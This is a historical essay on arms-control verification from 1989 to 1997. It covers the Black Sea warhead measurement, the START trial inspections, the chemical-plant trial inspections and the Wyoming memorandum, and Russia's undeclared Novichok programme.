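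The team nonetheless learned that the plutonium was about 96 per cent plutonium-239 and that the uranium was about as enriched as American weapons uranium. It also learned that the Soviet Union was recycling reactor uranium into weapons, which would make its warheads easier to detect if the practice was common. And it could rule out the arrangement it had first assumed, in which uranium-235 directly surrounded the plutonium. The team did not consider any of this sensitive, though a Soviet weapons designer might have.

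Cochran later reported that scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had started from a library of American warhead designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the Black Sea data. He heard that they had identified the warhead as a two-stage "oralloy burner". Oralloy is an American term for highly enriched uranium, and in a two-stage weapon one nuclear explosion sets off another. Cochran thought the conclusion interesting but harmless to Soviet security. He added that the Russian weapons laboratories disputed the measurement team's claim that the data revealed no secrets.

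The Livermore result is second-hand, and nobody outside the Russian weapons programme could say whether it was right. It is hard to reconcile with what Cochran wrote in 1989, that readings several centimetres apart might have shown whether the weapon had two stages. He evidently thought then that readings at a single spot had not. He later made a narrower claim, that the data were insufficient to deduce a design from scratch. That is probably true, but a rival nuclear power would already have a library of tested designs, which would remove many of the unknowns on which the team had based its reassurance.

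Fetter and colleagues had suggested precautions in case they were wrong. Governments could keep the measurements confidential, or build detectors that recorded only narrow bands around a few useful lines, an idea that designers of information barriers later took further. The team's own spectrum had neither protection and appeared in the journal *Science* in May 1990. Cochran believes that Chinese scientists may have analysed it as Livermore did. A host that allows such a measurement has to consider both what inspectors can work out at the time and what analysts might extract from the data years later.

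### START without the missiles, and the withdrawals of 1991

The experiment did not change the American position. When Secretary of State James Baker met Shevardnadze at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, the Soviets offered to deal with the missiles outside START, either through reciprocal commitments or in wider talks on naval weapons. Their joint statement, sent to the United Nations as *Lettre datée du 25 septembre 1989, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Baker and Shevardnadze, 1989), records that the Americans still doubted a workable verification system was possible. One US official called the Soviet offer "nothing new", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Gives Bush New Arms Proposals*.

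By June 1990 the two governments had agreed to leave the missiles out of the treaty. Instead, each would make a politically binding declaration every year of the maximum number of long-range nuclear ones it planned to deploy over the following five years, up to a ceiling of 880. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) listed the missiles among the legal ways to get around START's limits, since either country could go on producing them and use them as strategic weapons.

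Cochran had meanwhile proposed a simpler solution. Both navies would store their surface ships' nuclear weapons on shore for two to five years, while the governments ran joint experiments to find out whether they could verify a permanent ban. The Navy would also not have to confirm or deny anything. In November 1989 he suggested storing the weapons ashore to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Powell replied in December that the idea did not fit the way the Navy operated, that reloading the weapons in a crisis could send an alarming signal, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify such an arrangement.

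On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a coup against Gorbachev failed, President Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear cruise missiles, from its surface ships. Gorbachev made a similar pledge on 5 October. Both sides carried out their pledges over about two years, and neither asked for inspections. At the end of October, the two presidents set up working groups, which Gorbachev said would let each side keep the other informed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks*. American officials warned against overstating the groups' importance.

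All three of Powell's objections still applied in 1991, but the US government withdrew the weapons from its ships anyway. Verification had evidently not been the real obstacle, or had stopped being one once the government wanted the weapons removed for other reasons. It is therefore hard to credit the experiment with the withdrawals. Cochran does not quite credit it either, though he argues that a public demonstration influences policymakers more than a report does. He also regrets that the reductions were unverified, because early checks would have made later declarations about each country's warheads more credible. By 2011 Russia had not deployed its nuclear cruise missiles at sea for 20 years, but might still have had some available.

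### The official trials for START

The official trials began with Bush's *Statement on the Resumption of the Soviet-United States Nuclear and Space Arms* negotiations, issued on 19 June 1989, about two weeks before the *Slava* experiment. He proposed that the two governments put some verification measures into effect before they finished the START treaty. His reason was largely domestic. Senators suspected that the Soviet Union might cheat on the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said he did not want START to be "dead on arrival" in Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva* that critics feared the emphasis on verification would distract negotiators from the remaining disagreements. Their worry was reasonable after the long dispute over CORRTEX.

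The American proposals included letting each side inspect the other's missile factories before ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Arms Offer Seen Paving Way for Summit*. Baker and Shevardnadze signed the *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* (1989) at Jackson Hole on 23 September. It covered trials to be held during the START negotiations. These trials mostly concerned things inspectors could see, such as a bomber's equipment or the number of warheads on a missile.

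START would count an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads towards a limit of 6,000, and a bomber with other nuclear weapons as one. If the United States could quickly convert bombers from the second group to carry cruise missiles, each would add at least nine warheads that the treaty did not count. The two sides therefore needed features that would let an inspector tell the groups apart.

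In May 1990 Soviet experts examined an American B-1B bomber at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in what was probably one of these trials. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State* (1990) reports a complaint from Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator. He said his side had shown the Americans a Tu-95 bomber with its full set of weapons, but the Americans had not done the same with the B-1B or adequately explained where it might carry missiles under its wings. The Soviet experts judged that this B-1B, which was not officially equipped for cruise missiles, could carry them externally without modification and internally after minor work in the field.

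General Aleksandr Peresypkin acknowledged that the Americans had done everything they had promised. Soviet suspicions remained, however, because the inspection had revealed no feature proving that the aircraft could not carry the missiles. When an American colonel defended the photographs his side had supplied, Peresypkin, whose government had resisted on-site inspection in 1963, answered that nobody could be fully confident of anything from photographs, so experts had to go and look.

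The visit was useful because it showed, before the treaty was final, that both sides could follow the agreed procedure and still leave the inspectors' question unanswered. START, as signed, gave inspectors the right to view bombers at special exhibitions and confirm the features that distinguished one type from another, as the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out. The two governments also exchanged letters about the B-1B when they signed the treaty, and the United States later made all its deployed B-1Bs available for inspection.

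Ballistic missiles raised a similar counting problem. Mozley (1990) notes in *Verifying the Number of Warheads on Multiple-warhead Missiles through On-site Inspections* that most of each side's missile warheads were on models that carried several. START prescribed a visual check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, later commissioned a study of technical alternatives to this check.

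START also provided for twelve kinds of on-site inspection, continuous monitoring at factories for mobile missiles, and identifying tags on the missiles. The two governments agreed to exchange data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons before they signed. Not all of this came from the trials, since Bush had drawn his early measures from proposals already under negotiation. The trials gave each side practice as host and inspector, and exposed at least one dispute over what an inspection had to prove. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, and it entered into force on 5 December 1994.

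## Chemical weapons: trial inspections and the first data exchange, 1986 to 1991

When Baker and Shevardnadze agreed on the START trials at Jackson Hole on 23 September 1989, they also signed a memorandum on chemical weapons. It committed their countries to exchange figures on their stocks and to visit each other's storage sites and factories before any treaty required it. The Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of about 40 states in Geneva. Some other members had been holding trial inspections in their own chemical plants since 1986.

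### Why a ban was hard to verify

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and keep them. To verify a ban on possession, inspectors would have to find out what chemical factories were making, but ordinary factories handle many of the same substances as weapons plants. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Industry uses millions of tons a year of phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both used as weapons in the First World War. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention Update for Industry* (1993) adds that the production equipment is generally available to any country and that a weapons plant usually looks like any other chemical plant from outside. So satellites, which could count missile silos, were of little help.

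Trade records could also be misleading. *U.S. and International Efforts to Ban Chemical Weapons* (US General Accounting Office, 1991) describes how, over 14 months, a Baltimore company shipped about 635 tons of thiodiglycol that ended up in Iran and Iraq. Brokers had falsified the paperwork, listing destinations such as Greece, Singapore and Switzerland.

Governments kept their military stocks secret. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), the Soviet Union first declared in 1987 that it had chemical weapons, and put the total at about 50,000 agent tons (metric tons of the toxic chemical, without the shell or bomb around it). The United States had published the locations of its stores and the share of the stock at each, but not the total. No other country officially admitted to having chemical weapons, though several had probably acquired them.

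The negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by the risk they posed. Schedule 1 covered known weapons agents and the ingredients for the final step in making them. Schedule 2 covered riskier chemicals that industry used in moderate amounts, and Schedule 3 covered chemicals it used in bulk. Under the 1989 draft, inspectors would routinely visit plants that made or used significant amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals, while Schedule 3 plants would only report figures. Inspectors could visit an undeclared site only through a challenge inspection, requested by a government that suspected a breach. Nobody knew how many inspectors this would take, and Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found the resources very hard to estimate without trial inspections of existing plants.

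### A West German chemical plant, February 1989

The Netherlands and Australia held early trials, the Dutch one as part of a workshop in 1986. In February 1988 the Soviet Union proposed broader trials, and the Geneva negotiators wrote guidelines for them that year. By the end of 1989, 18 countries had submitted results, including members of NATO, members of the Warsaw Pact and neutral states. As in Project Cloud Gap, each country inspected itself.

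The West German trial took place on 9 February 1989 at a plant inside a large chemical complex. The government's report (Conference on Disarmament, 1989) does not name the company or the product. The product was a simple organic compound on Schedule 2, used in medicines, pigments, photographic chemicals and resins. The plant made it in short runs for only a few weeks a year, and made about 30 other products the rest of the time. It could have made ten times as much, and could switch to a different product within a week. That flexibility made commercial sense, but it would also help a government that wanted to make something illegal between inspections.

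Government experts acted as an imaginary international inspectorate. They sent the company a list of questions, visited on 24 January and agreed with the managers on what they could see. Detailed plans and all figures on quantities would stay locked up at the plant. The inspectors would never see the temperatures, pressures, additives or reaction times, because these were valuable to competitors and irrelevant to the ban.

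Five inspectors then had one day to check whether the company had declared its output correctly and whether it was making anything on Schedule 1. They checked the output with a materials balance, which compares what goes into a plant with what comes out. In an invented example, 10 tons of raw material yield 9 tons of product, so a plant that has used 90 tons should have made 81. If its sales and stocks total only 70, the inspectors need to ask about the other 11. The West German team took its figures from purchase receipts, sales lists, weight cards and the plant's diary, with the names of suppliers and customers covered up. It also measured the contents of one storage tank.

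To look for Schedule 1 chemicals, the inspectors took samples at several points and had three laboratories analyse them while they watched. They also combined the samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine, so these few tests could reveal many weapons. This worked because, according to the managers, none of the plant's legitimate samples contained these substances. It would not have worked at a pesticide factory with many phosphorus compounds.

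The figures matched the declaration within the margin of error, and the laboratories found no trace of Schedule 1 chemicals. The inspectors also saw none of the safety equipment that a plant making extremely poisonous substances would need. The government called the trial a success, but identified several problems:

- The inspectors had trouble defining the plant they were inspecting. It shared pipes and tanks with its neighbours, and workers could send the product by many different routes.
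- Another unit in the same complex could have made the same chemical without the inspectors noticing. The government thought that checking quantities across a wider area would be better evidence than examining one unit's equipment.
- The company regarded its customers' names as a business secret, although these would have helped the inspectors trace the product. The two sides settled on showing only the countries of destination.
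- The team finished in a day largely because it had visited two weeks earlier. Foreign inspectors arriving at short notice would need longer.

The report also argues that the company could hardly have falsified its figures significantly, because a large firm's records depend on one another in many ways. It accepts that this would not hold for small firms or isolated plants. The claim is untested even for large firms, because nobody at the plant was trying to deceive the inspectors. In Field Test 34, plant staff did try to deceive inspectors and nearly always succeeded.

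### Planted cheating in France and military sites in Britain

A French trial in March 1989 included some cheating. The plant made no Schedule 2 chemicals, so the organisers treated one of its ordinary products as if it were on the list. Three inspectors spent two days there and detected that the managers had diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made on the way to the final product. The managers then explained the diversion as an undeclared sale to meet market demand, as a real violator might.

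The French government was cautious about this success. In its report, it called the diversion relatively easy to detect and warned that inspectors might miss a systematic one backed by a second set of accounts. The basic weakness of a materials balance is that the official figures still add up if a plant buys raw material off the books and hides the resulting product. The French team also did not look into secret production elsewhere on the site, which the government thought needed special study.

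Chemical analysis might have detected what the accounts did not show, but it went badly in France. The plant's laboratory was too busy to analyse samples in time, so the inspectors took only air samples, and the results arrived after they had left. The report therefore recommends mobile laboratories and results within 24 hours. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a manager's time on the trial.

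Both trials tested routine inspections of declared plants. West Germany was more worried about plants that made no listed chemicals but could start doing so. It proposed "ad hoc checks", short visits to plants picked at random from a national register, and tried one in June 1989. According to Bernauer, the West Germans reported that inspectors could establish within a few hours, with high certainty, that the plant was doing nothing prohibited. That conclusion applies only to that plant at the time of the visit.

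Britain tested challenge inspections at its own military installations, including stores of conventional ammunition. A challenge inspection is harder than a routine one because the two sides have not agreed in advance what inspectors may see, and the host may have secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The British looked at how to draw the boundary of the site, how to secure it, how large the inspection team should be and what the host could offer in place of full access. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that they tried random selective access, in which inspectors enter only a randomly chosen part of a site. After four trials, Britain concluded that inspectors could work effectively even at especially sensitive sites, such as nuclear weapons stores. East and West Germany each reported a trial challenge inspection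 in 1990.

### How far the trials changed the draft

In 1989, the busiest year for trials, the negotiators produced an annex on protecting confidential information and a protocol on inspection procedures. Bernauer records that the negotiators reviewed the trial results carefully. Trade secrets had been a concern in both the West German and the French trials, but this evidence does not establish that the trials produced the annex.

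The dates make it doubtful that the trials shaped the annex. It grew out of a French paper of 16 March 1989, the same month as the French trial, so that trial may have had little or no influence on it. The annex's main principle, that inspectors should collect only what they need to know, was already in the 1988 draft, and the West Germans had planned their inspection around it. Bernauer, writing at the end of 1989, expected experience from the trials to help with the annex in future, but two years later Greco still found the annex fragmentary. The trials probably made negotiators more confident in the principle and more aware of the practical details, but nobody has shown that the principle came from them.

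The evidence is better for managed access. Britain based its proposal for random selective access on its four military trials, and by 1991 negotiators had written managed access into the draft protocol's section on challenge inspections. But other governments had their own reasons to want limits. Challenge inspections had been central to the United States' verification plan in 1984, but after a policy review in August 1990 it wanted to restrict them near certain installations. In March 1991 it proposed that inspectors could always enter the site, but that the host would have the final say over how much they saw inside. The General Accounting Office describes this as similar in concept to the British plan, except that the host could keep inspectors waiting for seven days instead of two. Other governments objected that a violator could use the time to remove evidence. The Americans said they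 made the change for national security, and Britain's finding that inspectors could work even at nuclear weapons stores evidently did not reassure them.

West Germany's trial of ad hoc checks went well but had no immediate effect. Negotiators could not agree on the idea in 1989, and it was still missing from the draft convention in late 1991. The final convention allows routine inspections of some plants that make no listed chemicals, which is close to what West Germany wanted. The trial may have contributed to this, but West Germany was already pressing for the idea before it, and Britain and Sweden had made their own proposals.

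The trials had a clearer effect on the people who took part. According to the French report, officials from several ministries and representatives of the chemical industry learned what the convention would involve in practice. Such inspections were new to chemical companies outside West Germany, which had accepted similar ones since 1956. Industry associations supported the ban in principle but wanted companies' secrets protected, and governments needed the industry's cooperation.

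### The Wyoming memorandum

National trials could not show what was in the two largest stockpiles. The agreement signed at Jackson Hole, usually called the Wyoming memorandum, dealt with those stockpiles. Its three purposes, according to the text reprinted with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990), were to give each side confidence in the figures the other would later declare under the convention, to give both sides confidence in the inspection procedures, and to provide experience that would help negotiators finish the draft.

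The memorandum had two phases. In Phase I the two governments would exchange general data and visit sites that the host had chosen. In Phase II, which they carried out in 1994, they would exchange detailed inventories and inspect sites to check them. Phase I required each side to declare:

1. the total quantity of its chemical weapons, in agent tons;
2. the common name of each chemical it held as a weapon;
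3. the percentage of each chemical that was in munitions and devices, and the percentage in storage containers;
4. the precise location of each storage site;
5. the chemicals and types of munition at each storage site, and the site's percentage of the total stock;
6. the precise location of each production plant, past or present, and the chemicals it had made;
7. the precise location of each destruction plant, whether existing, under construction or planned.

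"Precise" meant a site diagram with coordinates to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, which is about 30 metres. Each side could temporarily withhold the locations of small stores holding about 2 per cent of its stock. Bernauer attributes this exception to the United States' reluctance to give details of the chemical weapons it kept in West Germany. Neither side could publish the other's data without permission.

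A declassified draft of the American declaration, *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, shows some of the work involved. It lists sarin, VX, mustard and lewisite, along with components for binary weapons, which mix two chemicals to form a nerve agent. It also lists nine storage sites, eight in the continental United States and one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, and production plants in seven places. Officials had not yet filled in the coordinates of several old plants, one of which had since been levelled. They also had to list recovered munitions whose contents or weight they did not know. A government has to search its records to make a complete declaration, and a trial exchange gives it a reason to start early.

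The two sides exchanged their data on 29 December 1989. The United States declared 29,000 agent tons and the Soviet Union 40,000. The Soviet figure was 10,000 tons, or a fifth, below the approximate figure Moscow had announced in 1987. Rounding may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Phase I could not resolve the discrepancy because it gave neither government the right to inspect, so each had to evaluate the other's figures with its own intelligence.

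The visits began in June 1990, after the two sides had agreed on guidelines in March.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | American | Chemical weapons storage |
| June 1990 | Soviet | A chemical weapons storage site |
| July and August 1990 | Soviet | A private chemical plant, an arsenal that had made chemical weapons and an army storage area |
| August 1990 | American | A prototype destruction plant, a bulk store, former weapons plants and industrial chemical plants |
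| January 1991 | American | Chemical weapons storage |
| February 1991 | Soviet | Chemical manufacturing plants and a destruction plant |

Phase I ended in February 1991, the date given in an American government fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). The General Accounting Office, which reviewed the programme while it was under way, records visits in January and February 1991. FAS's *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding (Wyoming MOU)* gives 1990, possibly because it based the date on the data exchange and the first four visits, which had all taken place by the end of August 1990.

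The most useful finding concerned the Soviet Union's ability to destroy its chemical weapons. The Soviet Union had built a plant for this at Chapayevsk, but by the end of 1989 it had announced that it would not use the plant for that purpose. After seeing the prototype and the storage sites, the American team concluded that the country could not destroy its stocks without massive amounts of technology and money. The declared figures alone would not have revealed this problem, which soon delayed a more ambitious agreement.

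### The destruction agreement of June 1990

On 1 June 1990, before the visits had started, Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement in Washington to begin destroying their countries' chemical weapons without waiting for the convention. Both countries would stop making them once the agreement took effect. Each would start destruction by the end of 1992, destroy at least half its stock by the end of 1999 and hold no more than 5,000 agent tons by the end of 2002. Each side's inspectors would be continuously present at the other's destruction plants. The two governments promised to try out challenge inspections on each other.

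Based on the declared figures, the United States would have to destroy 24,000 tons and the Soviet Union 35,000. Starting on the last permitted day, the Soviet Union would have to average 3,500 tons a year for ten years. By September 1991 it had not chosen a site for a destruction plant, and its legislature had not approved any money. An American official estimated that construction would take 24 to 30 months once there was a site. On that estimate, the Soviet Union was already certain to miss the first deadline by most of a year.

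The agreement could not take effect until the two sides settled the inspection procedures, which they had meant to do by the end of 1990. They agreed on the technical details, but the Soviet government wanted to convert its weapons plants to civilian production instead of destroying them as originally planned. American officials also wanted a realistic timetable before they submitted the agreement to Congress. The agreement had not taken effect when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and it never entered into force.

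These disputes explain the first delay better than they explain why the two governments never completed the agreement. Part of the reason is probably that the planned convention came to require deeper cuts. The 1990 agreement would have let each country keep 500 tons until eight years after the convention took effect, when a special conference would decide whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the rest. American allies thought this would discourage early agreement on the convention, and developing countries objected to a treaty that denied them weapons the superpowers could keep. In May 1991 Bush dropped the demand to keep some weapons and committed the United States to destroying its entire stockpile within ten years of the convention's entry into force, and Moscow readily agreed. This made a bilateral limit of 5,000 tons each much less useful.

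## Chemical weapons: detailed data, challenge inspections and a treaty in force, 1992 to 1997

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it the following January. By then the Wyoming memorandum, which was supposed to help the treaty, was behind schedule. The United States and Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations, should have exchanged their detailed Phase II inventories in spring 1992 but did so two years later.

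### Why Phase II was late

Under the original plan, each country could make five inspections of declared sites and ten challenge inspections, half of them before the Convention's text was final and half while the two governments were considering ratification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) blames the delay mainly on Russia. Russian officials worried about the cost of inspections and disliked the rules on converting weapons plants to civilian use, and no single agency was in charge. The committee also suspected that Russian officials feared what inspectors might find, but US administration officials doubted this was a major reason.

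In March 1993 Washington also pulled back, cutting the number of inspections to ten and dropping undeclared sites altogether. It hoped this would get the exchange moving, but it was also uneasy about how much access the original inspections would give Russia to American sites. Its lawyers had pointed out that, without a new law, it could not guarantee Russian inspectors access to private plants. According to GAO (1994), a General Accounting Office review, the two sides agreed on a plan in March, but Russia then objected, mainly to the number of inspections. In November the Americans cut the number again, to five, and the two governments signed the new procedures in Moscow on 14 January 1994.

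Each side could now make two routine inspections, one trial challenge inspection and two further challenge inspections. The inspecting country would choose every site, but only from those the host had declared. Inspectors therefore could not look for undeclared stores, which is the main purpose of a challenge inspection. They could still practise arriving at short notice and check whether declared stores held what the host said they did.

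### The data exchange and inspections of 1994

The two governments completed the data exchange in June 1994, a little behind schedule. The trial challenge inspections were due by 27 August and the other four inspections by 10 November. Russia at first refused the Americans' inspection and safety equipment and later accepted only the most essential safety gear. American inspectors carried out their trial at a declared Russian storage site in late August, just before the deadline. By the end of September, Russia had not made its trial inspection in the United States, and neither country had begun the other four. Stock and De Geer, reviewing the year for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, say Phase II was completed in mid-December.

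The results remain largely secret. The American fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* lists the types of inspection but gives no sites or findings, and the Senate committee kept its fuller discussion of the Russian data for a classified version of its report. The committee said publicly that the reduced inspections were unlikely to contribute much to verification, and would mainly build confidence and give both sides practice. That seems fair, since Russia had declared seven storage locations and the Americans could not have visited them all even if they had used all five inspections on storage sites.

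### What Russia was accused of leaving out

The Americans had two main doubts about Russia's figures, the first of which concerned the size of the stockpile. In October 1993 Russia repeated the Soviet figure of 40,000 agent tons. Earlier US intelligence estimates contradicted it, as did three Russian scientists who spoke publicly. Some dissident scientists alleged that officials had been destroying undeclared chemicals on a large scale, possibly in ways that endangered the environment. The committee noted that, if this was true, Russia had submitted false data but might not have meant to keep the weapons.

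The second concerned weapons that did not appear in the declarations. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the Moscow institute that developed nerve agents, disclosed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the Soviet Union had secretly made a powerful new binary nerve agent. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) identifies it as Novichok, a name now used for a family of nerve agents. The authorities jailed Mirzayanov twice and put him on trial. They dropped all charges on 11 March 1994 (Moynihan, 1994, *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*). Another chemist, Lev Fedorov, complained in his book *Chemical Weapons in Russia*, published in July 1994, that officials saw the problem only as one of safely destroying the declared 40,000 tons.

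Russia mostly did not answer these charges. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that Moscow had given no satisfactory response to American concerns about continuing research, and in June 1994 a State Department spokesman said it had yet to admit to a binary weapons programme. By contrast, the draft American declaration for Phase I had listed the components of US binary weapons. Moscow's prosecution of Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets also undermined its claim that there was nothing to reveal. Russian negotiators reportedly also argued that a weapons plant no longer needed to be declared once its specialised equipment was gone.

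This did not prove that Russia meant to keep a chemical arsenal. Some American analysts thought it did, while others blamed confusion and rivalry among Russian agencies, or thought that officials were holding back data until they got their way on converting factories. Part of the gap may also have arisen because the Phase I questions did not cover agents still under development, so a government could leave one out and claim to have answered truthfully. Developing new agents was not yet illegal, since, as GAO pointed out, neither the Convention nor the 1990 destruction agreement was in force.

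### How managed access works

Unlike the Wyoming inspections, challenge inspections under the Convention can cover undeclared sites. A party requests one from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the inspections. The host cannot refuse, though the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request that is frivolous or abusive. At an undeclared site, the host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, about halfway between the two days Britain proposed in 1991 and the seven the Americans wanted. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.

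The inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see inside. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and insist that the inspectors test samples only for chemicals on the Convention's three schedules or their breakdown products. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. The inspectors report how fully the host cooperated, so a host that hides too much may look guilty even if they find nothing.

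One of the permitted methods, random selective access, came directly from practice inspections. Negotiators had first thought of challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort and found it hard to settle their scope, according to *Inspections on Request* by Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation. The British government had tried random selective access at its own military sites, and the final treaty lists the technique by name.

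Suppose that a base has *N* buildings, that *m* of them contain something illegal, and that inspectors may enter *n* chosen at random. The chance that they enter at least one of the illegal buildings is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* buildings from *a*. If inspectors may enter 10 buildings out of 50 and the host has spread its weapons over five, the chance is 69 per cent. If the weapons are all in one building, it falls to 20 per cent, so a violator would do best to keep everything together. The inspectors can improve their odds if an intelligence service tells them where to look. The British trials had not tested these odds, since nobody at those bases was hiding chemical weapons.

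Industry also took part in a rehearsal. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent draft declaration forms to 25 American chemical companies, and each filled them in for one of its plants. The companies found the forms easier than expected, and the staff preparing for the OPCW's work adopted many of their suggestions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) recommended that the government also hold mock inspections at commercial plants, so that companies could work out which equipment to cover. It concluded that inspections might only marginally increase the threat of industrial espionage, since there were many other ways to steal trade secrets.

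The Wyoming inspections came too late to influence the treaty's text, but according to the American fact sheet they helped the commission in The Hague that was drafting the detailed procedures. The dispute over equipment, however, limited what the two sides could learn. Some governments in The Hague also wanted to build instruments that would not register unlisted chemicals, which would have hidden the new Russian agents as well as commercial secrets.

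### The argument in the US Senate

The Convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. According to Stock, Geissler and Trevan in *Chemical and biological arms control*, only 19 states had ratified by the end of 1994, and many governments were waiting for the United States and Russia to ratify.

Opponents of the treaty in the Senate could quote US intelligence agencies, which had poor confidence that they could detect prohibited activity, especially on a small scale. A country planning to fight only its neighbours might need no more than 100 tons of a chemical agent, and terrorists could do serious harm with one ton. Outside specialists warned that clever chemists could dilute or disguise the traces that inspectors looked for. Egypt, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, all suspected of having or developing chemical weapons, had not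 signed. The record of the Wyoming exchange also suggested that Russia, which had the largest known stockpile, might be cheating before the treaty took effect.

Supporters conceded that the Convention would not catch every violator. John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that it would deter violations by making discovery more likely and the consequences worse. Without the treaty, possessing chemical weapons was legal. The largest American chemical companies backed the Convention. It would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The United States was already destroying its stockpile under a domestic law, so it would give up little by joining.

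Both sides cited Iraq, where United Nations inspectors had been searching since 1991 with far wider powers than the Convention would give. Karen Jansen, an army officer who had led some of the teams, wrote that they had caught Iraq hiding missile warheads, as well as machinery for making chemical bomb casings, which was hidden in a sugar factory in Mosul. She thought that trained inspectors could tell when something was wrong even without conclusive proof. The intelligence agencies concluded that even years of intrusive inspection were unlikely to produce an accurate account of Iraq's weapons. Both were right about Iraq, but they judged inspections by different standards. Jansen's inspectors had found enough to show that Iraq was lying, which would be enough for a treaty meant to expose violators, but not for a senator who wanted to know that no weapons were left.

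The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted the president either to certify that Russia had complied fully with the Wyoming data requirements or to report on the discrepancies. The treaty did not reach a vote for another two and a half years. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1996) recommended approval in September 1996, with seven conditions and eleven declarations, but supporters postponed the vote because they were not sure of winning. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, attributed the delay partly to distrust of Russia's figures.

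Bowman (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, records that the resolution had 33 conditions when the Senate took up the treaty in April 1997. The White House and the Senate had agreed on 28, and the Senate struck out the other five one by one. One of the five would have kept the United States from joining until Russia had ratified the Convention and the two countries had resolved their disputes under the Wyoming memorandum. The Senate then approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The deadline probably helped, because Hungary's ratification, the 65th, had already fixed 29 April as the date of entry into force, and the United States would have had no say in the new organisation if it had stayed out.

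The memorandum's stated purpose was to make ratification easier, but in the Senate it mostly made ratification harder, because it gave opponents an official record of Russian omissions. Mirzayanov's disclosures would have raised the same doubts without it. The exchange did mean that senators didn't have to assume Russia's good faith, and most of them still voted for the treaty.

In 1998 Congress passed a law implementing the Convention that also protects American secrets. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right, and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The United States had criticised Russia for restricting inspectors' equipment in 1994, which was a lesser limit than refusing an inspection. Bowman reports that supporters of the Convention feared other countries would copy the American exemptions.

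### Russian ratification and the cost of the dispute

Russia's main difficulty was money. It estimated the cost of destroying its weapons at $5 billion to $6 billion, and its officials had called $1 billion in foreign aid essential to ratification. By early 1994 the United States and Germany had promised about $58 million. The lower house of parliament approved the Convention on 31 October 1997 without the full $1 billion, and the upper house and President Boris Yeltsin completed ratification within days. Staying out had become a disadvantage for Moscow as well, because ratification let Russia take part in the OPCW's next conference, as Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Duma Ratifies Chemical Weapons Convention* notes.

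In 2002, US officials still thought Russia's declarations were incomplete, particularly on binary weapons and new agents. Partly for that reason, George W. Bush's administration said it could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control. Unless Congress waived the certification requirement, the US could lose the ability to fund the destruction of Russia's stockpile. Withholding the money would have put pressure on Russia over weapons that might exist, but it would also have left 40,000 tons of known chemical weapons undestroyed.

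### What later events revealed about the declarations

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. Both missed the Convention's final deadline of 2012, but OPCW inspectors confirmed that both countries had destroyed the weapons they declared. Russia's total came to just under 40,000 tons, in line with the figure it had given in 1989. The inspectors were counting from Russia's own list, however, so they could not confirm that it was complete. No one can now check the allegation that officials had secretly destroyed other stocks first.

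Mirzayanov was right about the new nerve agents. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed their finding. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement.

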